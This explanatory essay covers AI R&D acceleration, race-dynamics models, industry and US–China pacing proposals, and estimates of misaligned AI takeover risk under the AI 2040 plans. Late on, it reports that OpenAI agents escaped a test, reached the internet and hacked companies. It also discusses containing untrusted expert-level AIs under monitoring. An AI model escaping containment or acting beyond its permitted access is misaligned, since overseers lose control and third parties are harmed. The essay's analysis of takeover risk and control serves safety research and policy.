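The next update was much larger. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's internal capability index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

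METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The speed-up on the index also falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the recent gain look too large, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

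Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

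Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) reached a different conclusion about the company's own work. Its table of contents lists the finding "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

Both companies may be describing themselves accurately. Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, or have better AI for it. The measurements are also too rough to rule out a smaller difference, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's findings support a real acceleration at Anthropic, but they are much weaker evidence that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

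### What a doubling implies for takeoff

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Researchers mostly improve algorithms, while growth in training compute continues at its own pace. At the rates in the overhang example, algorithms would have to improve about 3.1 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast:

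(2 × log 9.9 − log 3.3) / log 3 ≈ 3.1

Cotra gets 2.5 to 3 on different assumptions and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. But researchers also need chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic research is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

Making research two to three times as fast with the same chips therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

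This formula adds a second mechanism to the overhang argument. If a company had 36 times as many chips for experiments, the same researchers could improve algorithms six times as fast. If it also used the extra chips to run 36 times as many AI researchers, research could go 36 times as fast. That could happen after a late arrival even if nobody had capped training. But AGI may arrive late because it needs more computing power. Each copy might then need more chips to run, and the remaining ideas might be harder to find. A larger stock of chips makes takeoff faster only if the stock has grown by more than these requirements have.

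In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used METR's figures to revise the AI Futures Model's forecasts. They estimate that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

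All the forecasters on the team now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both arrive on that schedule, they may be only months apart.

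The team reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by late 2027, even without further acceleration from automation. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The team also ran the full model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November. The median date in those histories was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May.

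Selecting histories in this way links earlier arrival with faster takeoff. In the histories that fit the new data, AI has better research taste, which brings the superhuman researcher sooner and keeps accelerating progress after it arrives. If 2029 came without such a researcher and nobody had slowed development, a bottleneck would be a likely explanation, and the same bottleneck might slow the later stages too. However, the large shift in dates came from an observation that the model had predicted poorly, and the team hasn't settled on an explanation for the error.

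Other readers of the METR report reacted less strongly. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date a lot.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a future in which early AGI improves slowly and superintelligence then rises fast. AGI arrives between 2028 and 2032, using today's methods, but learns too slowly to transform research. The chip build-out slows after 2032, and industrial growth makes the cycle of building new models much faster by about 2050. Someone could invent a better kind of AI before then, and it would scale up very quickly because so many chips would already exist. In this future, Kokotajlo's argument would fail for AGI, but the overhang argument would hold for superintelligence.

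### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson has applied the overhang argument to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence until 2040. He worries that a long slowdown would build up "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that could feed a very fast takeoff if the restrictions failed. Under the plan, AI systems as good as top human experts would also be in wide use by then. A country that broke the agreement could switch chips from ordinary work to AI research and run these systems on them as researchers.

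The plan's partial answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", an idea borrowed from nuclear deterrence. Each side would be able to destroy the other's chips, so a country that broke the deal could expect to lose the stockpile that made breaking it attractive. This answers the objection only if each side can find most of the other's chips and destroy them before a takeoff gets far, and if both believe the other would do so.

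The paper rates secret projects as a smaller concern. It estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, a deficit equal to nearly three years of growth in the chip stock at today's rate. It gives such a project around a 10% chance of secretly building AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task before 2040. But it puts the chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then at about 50%, and in that case the known stockpiles would drive a rapid rise in capability.

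## Does later arrival mean more racing or more coordination?

A slow takeoff helps only if developers use the extra time, and a company may be afraid to if it expects a rival to finish first. If advanced AI arrives later, more competitors could enter and add to this pressure, or governments and companies could have time to agree on rules that ease it.

### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

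A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

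*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ / *e*, or at 1 if its lead is larger than *e*. It always wins, but the smaller its lead over the runner-up, the less careful it can be, and if the two are level, the winner takes no precautions.

The overall risk of disaster is the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. The examples below use the paper's formulas for three assumptions about what teams know.

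| Teams | Enmity | μ | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. So does a higher μ, which means capability matters more relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, and one point is less likely to change the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 4 than when they range from 0 to 2.

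More teams usually mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is nearly tied with a rival has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

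Real people behave somewhat like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which players chose between safe development and unsafe development that helped them catch up. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which can't happen in the 2013 model because each team chooses only once. Unsafe choices can spread through these responses, and presumably safe ones can too.

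### Adding a calendar

The model contains no dates, but its score can stand for a finishing date. If dropping every precaution would bring a team to AGI *M* months sooner, then

leader's safety = lead in months / (*M* × *e*)

If dropping all precautions saves a year and the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, the leader needs a six-month lead to be completely safe. Its safety is 67% with a four-month lead and 33% with a two-month lead.

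The model also assumes that a team which takes every precaution can't cause a disaster. That isn't true while alignment is unsolved, so let *q* be the chance that full precautions would work. This multiplies every team's chance of success by the same amount, so it doesn't change how careful they choose to be, and the formula for risk becomes

risk = 1 − *q* × (winner's average safety)

More research time should raise *q*. Later arrival is safer if *q* rises by a larger proportion than the winner's average safety falls. With an enmity of 0.5, a μ of 2 and everyone's capability known, that average is 77% for two teams and 55% for five. If *q* is 50% today and a later date means five competitors instead of two, *q* has to reach 70% to keep the risk the same.

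Racing may also slow the rise in *q*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a model of Carlsmith's in which a developer is safe only while its AI's capability stays within a range that safety research gradually extends. Developers who race spend less time at each level of capability and move people and AI labour from safety research to making AI more capable.

| Quantity | A later date raises risk if | A later date lowers risk if |
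|---|---|---|
| Number of competitors | Cheaper chips and published methods let more companies and countries compete | Rising costs or mergers thin out the field |
| Leader's lead | Followers catch up by copying | Export controls, or the leader's own AI researchers, widen the gap |
| Runner-up's enmity | Rivalry between countries hardens | Governments and companies build trust |
| Time saved by cutting corners | Human checks become the slowest part of automated research | Safety methods become quicker and cheaper |
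| Chance that full precautions work | Research stalls, or newer systems are harder to check | Researchers find better methods |

More time could also let governments build ways to inspect each other's AI projects. In the 2013 model, that would raise the risk, because inspections show teams how close the race is and no team can promise to hold back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model, which suggests that inspections would help. Inspections probably help if there is an agreement to check, and may do harm if there isn't.

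### How long are the leads?

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

A newer comparison suggests a shorter gap. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matched it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. These figures are weak evidence that the lead is shrinking, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind in 2024. A lag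 is also shortest on the day a model comes out, and by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

The gap is much wider on some dangerous skills. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested cyberattack ability in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. US companies may also have better models they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the true leads could be longer than any of these figures.

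With the same invented values (a year saved by cutting corners and an enmity of 0.5), a seven-month lead would allow complete safety, a four-month lead 67% and a 93-day lead about 51%. If those values are roughly right, losing a few months of lead can greatly reduce safety.

In the model, however, only the lead over the runner-up matters, and the runner-up is probably another American company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading US developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If the American companies slow down together, by agreement or by law, the lead that matters becomes the one over China. The number of Chinese companies matters too, since any of them might catch up.

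The United States is trying to lengthen that lag with export controls on chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that these controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) could help leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Export controls slow the follower without delaying the leader, so they should make the leader safer, unless they also make the follower more hostile. If the lead grew from four months to nine while China's enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would rise by only eight points, from 67% to 75%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that high enmity could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

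### Attempts to slow down together

Companies can also escape the equilibrium by agreeing to be careful, and there were more attempts at this in 2026 than in any earlier year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle, which is that each company would be better off if all of them slowed down but would lose out if it slowed down alone.

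In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as preparation in case a slowdown becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the idea and expected the need to arise "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

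In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further by proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

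*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI can improve its successors. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to develop the next one.

A 60-day waiting period would gain much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that researchers would keep working with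 the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they aren't independent.

These delays are still about as long as China's lag. If American companies waited and Chinese ones didn't, the Americans could lose most or all of their lead. The loss might be smaller, because followers who copy the leader slow down when the leader does. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead, so he wants a deal with China. His group has proposed one that would last until 2040.

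Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 km/h.

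OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit in November. Developers would commit not to pass certain levels of capability until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of limiting pre-training perplexity on behalf of Anthropic, but points out that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing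 proposal*, add that companies could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. They think a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

A capability limit also affects leads differently from a waiting period, because other teams catch up while the leader is held at the limit. If the limit lasts longer than the followers' lag, the race restarts with many teams level, which is the most dangerous position possible in the 2013 model. Chips would also have accumulated in the meantime. Tying the limit to a milestone is meant to prevent this, since nobody should pass the limit until *q* is higher. If commercial or political pressure ended the limit early, the world could be worse off than with no limit.

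So far there has been more progress on inspections than on slowing down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. An agreement to slow down will need a way to catch cheating, which such evaluators could provide.

Agreements between companies may also face legal obstacles. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help slow progress are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid this problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

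Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days came quickly, about four months after the open letter. A law and a treaty with China would each take longer, and some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research during 2027. Several more years would help with both the law and the treaty.

More time alone might not have produced even these first steps, though. The 2023 call for a pause failed, but by 2026 AI had become more capable and had started to cause alarming incidents. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. He later said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown: the same incident and AI's growing role in building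 its successors. If rivals cooperate because AI frightens them, later arrival helps mainly when it lengthens the period in which AI is frightening but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

### Should a careful leader use its lead now?

If leads are shrinking, a safety-conscious company that is currently ahead has an argument against delay. It can reach AGI while its lead still gives it months for precautions, whereas in ten years it might be level with five others. Amodei thinks careful developers should stay in front, though he doesn't argue for going as fast as possible. In his second essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. This works best for the company in the lead. He also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Anthropic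 has argued that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices. That is not worth it if even the best of those practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Amodei also accepts that a company can set a good example from second place, but he thinks it has less influence there.

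The 2013 model gives a rough idea of how influential the example would have to be. With full enmity, a μ of 2 and everyone's capability known, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53%. To bring the risk back to 42%, μ would have to rise to about 2.8, which means the third team's example would have to reduce the advantage of cutting corners by almost 30%. Someone who thinks Anthropic has reduced it by that much should be glad that the company joined the race. The calculation assumes the newcomer is no more careful than the others, which is somewhat unfair to a company that would accept a real risk of losing.

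Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic would accept that. Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the call for a slowdown came from the company that was winning, and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Outsiders can at least estimate how much the 14-day wait would shorten Anthropic's lead. If the wait delayed Anthropic by two to four weeks, it would use up between a sixth and a third of the 93 days by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December.

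Another problem with staying ahead of China is the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another and both end up arming. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring it. In the model, the runner-up's enmity limits how safe the leader can be. An American leader could therefore become safer by convincing China that an American success wouldn't harm it, even if the American lead stayed the same. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and has praised the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The controls lengthen the lead but probably add to the enmity. The hotline might reduce the enmity a little without slowing the leader.

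## Does it matter why AI arrives later?

A treaty and a war over chip factories could each postpone AGI by ten years, but they would leave very different governments, companies and research fields. The risk a forecaster assigns to late arrival is an average over these and several other ways it could happen. But someone deciding whether to cause a delay has to choose one particular means, and the risk may depend more on the means than on the number of years.

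### Learning the date and changing it

Learning when AGI will arrive also gives a forecaster evidence about what determined the date, so conditional risk is the right figure to use. For someone who changes the date, the right figure is risk under intervention, because the change doesn't affect anything already settled.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it has an 80% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. If it is hard, both chances are 20%. In either case, the arrival date itself does not affect the risk. Four-fifths of early arrivals are then easy cases, so the risk is 36% given early arrival and 24% given late arrival. Forcing AGI to arrive late would still leave the overall risk at 30%, the average of the easy and hard cases, although the two conditional figures alone might suggest that a delay would cut the risk by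 12 points.

In general, let a "world" be a description of everything already settled that affects both the date and the outcome. Then

P(catastrophe | late) = Σ P(world | late) × P(catastrophe | world, late)

P(catastrophe | do(late)) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | world, made late)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl popularised the *do* notation, which marks a quantity that someone sets rather than observes. Late arrival shifts the weights in the first formula towards worlds where AI tends to be late, but leaves today's weights unchanged in the second. "Made late" also includes the side effects of whatever caused the delay, so a treaty and a blockade need separate calculations even if they add the same number of years.

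### What else differs when AI comes late

Technical difficulty is the most obvious factor that affects both when AGI arrives and whether it is aligned. If AGI is hard to build, it arrives later, and its capabilities probably rise slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. This makes late arrival look safer than a deliberate delay would be. The bias would be reversed if whatever makes AGI hard to build also makes it hard to align.

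The arrival date is also evidence about which kind of AI works. AGI that arrives before 2030 will almost certainly use today's methods, while AGI in 2045 may use different ones. If the new kind is harder to inspect, late arrival will look more dangerous than a delay to today's methods would be, and if its designers understand it better, late arrival will look safer. But a delay can also change which kind comes first. Limits on computing power favour methods that need little of it, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think alternatives to deep learning would probably need far less.

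Late arrival looks safer if Kokotajlo is right that early AGI would mean a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a future in which companies fully automate AI research only by 2045. In that future, takeoff is probably slower, AI has already spread through the economy, China is about as likely to lead as the United States, and the safety field has had twenty more years to prepare. Any delay of that length would give the field the same extra time. But the slower takeoff results from whatever made AI hard to improve, so a delay caused by a cap on training wouldn't produce it.

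Good government also makes late arrival look safer. A government able to slow AI development can probably also enforce safety rules, investigate accidents and keep a treaty, so a good outcome would be partly due to those abilities rather than the extra years. War can delay AI by destroying chip factories, but it can also leave the survivors hostile and secretive, which makes late arrival look more dangerous than it would be after an agreed delay. A financial crash delays AI by making chips harder to pay for. It could make late arrival look safer by leaving fewer companies racing, or more dangerous by leading companies to cut their safety teams first.

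### One average, three kinds of delay

Suppose early arrival carries a 35% risk and late arrival can come about in three ways. All the figures are invented.

| Why AGI is late | Share of late worlds | Risk | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated slowdown | 30% | 10% | 3 points |
| Technical difficulty | 50% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| Conflict over chips | 20% | 50% | 10 points |
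| **All late worlds** | 100% | | **25.5%** |

Late arrival looks 9.5 points safer than early arrival on average. If the figures in each row were the effects of each cause, a coordinated slowdown would cut the risk by 25 points and a delay caused by conflict would raise it by 15, so no available policy would have the average effect.

The average also depends on how likely each cause is. If conflict accounted for just over half of late worlds, and the other two causes stayed in the same proportion to each other, late arrival would be as risky as early arrival, even with the risk from each cause unchanged.

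A government that tries to slow AI might provoke a conflict instead. On these figures, trying is still better than early arrival if the chance of conflict is below 62.5%. At 62.5%, the risk is 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 50% = 35%, the same as with early arrival.

### Why the figure for each cause can still mislead

Comparing the 10% risk under a coordinated slowdown with the overall 35% risk from early arrival measures a treaty's effect only if the worlds that get a treaty are otherwise like the rest, and they probably aren't. Governments able to negotiate and police a slowdown would also handle AI better without one. Suppose the risk from early arrival in those worlds is 20%. The treaty then accounts for 10 points of the 25-point difference, and better government accounts for the other 15. The same treaty might achieve much less if a campaign pushed less able governments into signing it.

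The 10% risk also applies only to slowdowns that held. If a treaty collapses after two years, AGI may still arrive early. If half of attempted slowdowns hold, and a collapse followed by a hurried race carries a 45% risk, then attempting a slowdown carries a 27.5% risk. That is lower than the 35% average for early arrival, but higher than the 20% these capable governments would have faced had they not tried.

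The bias can also run in the other direction, as it can in medicine. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so people who take those drugs may die more often than others even if the drugs work. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. Leaders may likewise agree to slow AI only once it has frightened them. If the worlds that get a treaty would otherwise have had a 60% risk, and the treaty lowers it to 10%, then the treaty has reduced the risk by 50 percentage points rather than 25.

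The conflict figure has the same weakness. Countries that fight over chips probably distrusted each other beforehand. If their risk would have been 45% without the fight, the conflict adds five points. If it would have been 55%, the delay helps slightly, even though these worlds remain far more dangerous than the average early arrival. A policy such as a cap can postpone AGI, but it can't make AGI technically harder to build.

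A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by estimating the risk of catastrophe twice for the same world, first supposing that the leaders in office in 2029 sign a particular treaty and then supposing that the same leaders reject it. The first estimate includes the chance that the treaty collapses. The difference between the two is the forecaster's estimate of the treaty's effect on the risk.

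### A delay that starts in the stock market

The PHLX index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. If lower share prices make it harder for companies to finance data centres, AI could arrive later without anyone deciding to delay it.

Algorithms would keep improving during such a delay. If falling investment froze the computing power used in training runs for three years, better algorithms would raise effective compute 27-fold at the rate used earlier for the overhang. The same gain would normally take about 1.4 years, so the freeze would delay a milestone that requires that much effective compute by only about 1.6 years. The delay would be somewhat longer if researchers also had fewer chips for experiments.

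In a funding slump, companies would use each better algorithm as it came and nobody would be stockpiling chips, so there would be less of an overhang than after an equally long cap on capability. Safety researchers would also keep getting newer models to study, as long as their employers could still afford to pay them. But a slump would not involve any agreement to be careful. A company short of money may feel more pressure to release a product early, and governments might pay for the chips themselves to stay ahead.

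The cause of the fall in share prices also affects what it implies about risk. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. Poor returns could mean that AI is harder to make useful than people thought, which would be evidence of later arrival and perhaps of a slower takeoff. Tight credit wouldn't be evidence of such difficulty. That same autumn, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so technical difficulty doesn't look like the main explanation for the fall.

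Share prices could also fall because investors expect a deliberate slowdown. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040: Plan A* expected the plan's proposed US–China deal to cause a huge initial crash, perhaps 30–50% as large as the crash if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain. A slump followed by late AGI could therefore mean that money ran out, or that investors correctly foresaw a treaty.

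### More time usually comes with more effort

The clearest published estimates of risk under different amounts of delay come from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. The paper describes five levels of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team does what it can with limited computing power and little support from its company. In Plan E, almost nobody tries. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

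The plans with longer delays also have more powerful backers who are willing to spend more on safety, so we can't divide that 68-point difference by ten and credit each year of delay with about seven points. Ten years of delay might bring little benefit without that commitment, and even two years might bring a good deal with it. On these estimates, delay and effort together seem to greatly reduce the risk, but we can't tell how much each contributes.

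Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. A plan that needs exceptional political will is worth less effort if that will is unlikely to appear.

### Moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a detailed version of such a plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

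Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains how a deal could work between countries that don't trust each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and other evidence, and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. The team thinks investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. At first the deal would stop all new training runs. When research resumed, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.

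In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. Guards and other AI systems would watch these AIs while they worked on alignment, on the theory that people can contain an expert-level AI even if it isn't fully trustworthy. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve alignment. He expects much of the delay's benefit to come from the work very capable AIs would do during it.

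*AI 2040* also sketches alternatives. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the resulting lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American company gives up some of its lead, and the C+ variant adds domestic regulation. Under Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and devote at least 1% of their resources to safety. Plan S halts frontier progress for at least a few years.

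Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports estimates from a supplement by Lifland, who assumed that the United States would attempt each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from the automated coder to AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
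| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company uses its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. He gave no figures for Plan S.

These estimates separate the effect of time from that of effort a little better than Greenblatt's. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lengthens takeoff by only about five weeks but lowers the risk of takeover by 15 points. Moving from Plan C+ to Plan B adds six to eighteen months and lowers the risk by five points. Lifland evidently thinks that how people use the time matters at least as much as how much of it they have. Plan B also offers no better chance of a great future than C+, despite its longer takeoff and lower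 risk of takeover. The authors consider war likely enough under Plan B to count heavily against it.

The supplement's figures for safety work show the same thing. Plan D provides 200 researcher-years and Plan A provides a million. Six years of work by Plan D's researchers would come to only 1,200 researcher-years, so nearly all the difference comes from the larger number of researchers under Plan A.

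The authors disagree much more about the danger of racing than about the danger that would remain under their own plan. Their individual estimates of takeover risk range from 19% to 30% under Plan A, and from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo) under Plan D. Someone who doubts their case for delay may therefore disagree with them mostly about how dangerous it would be not to delay.

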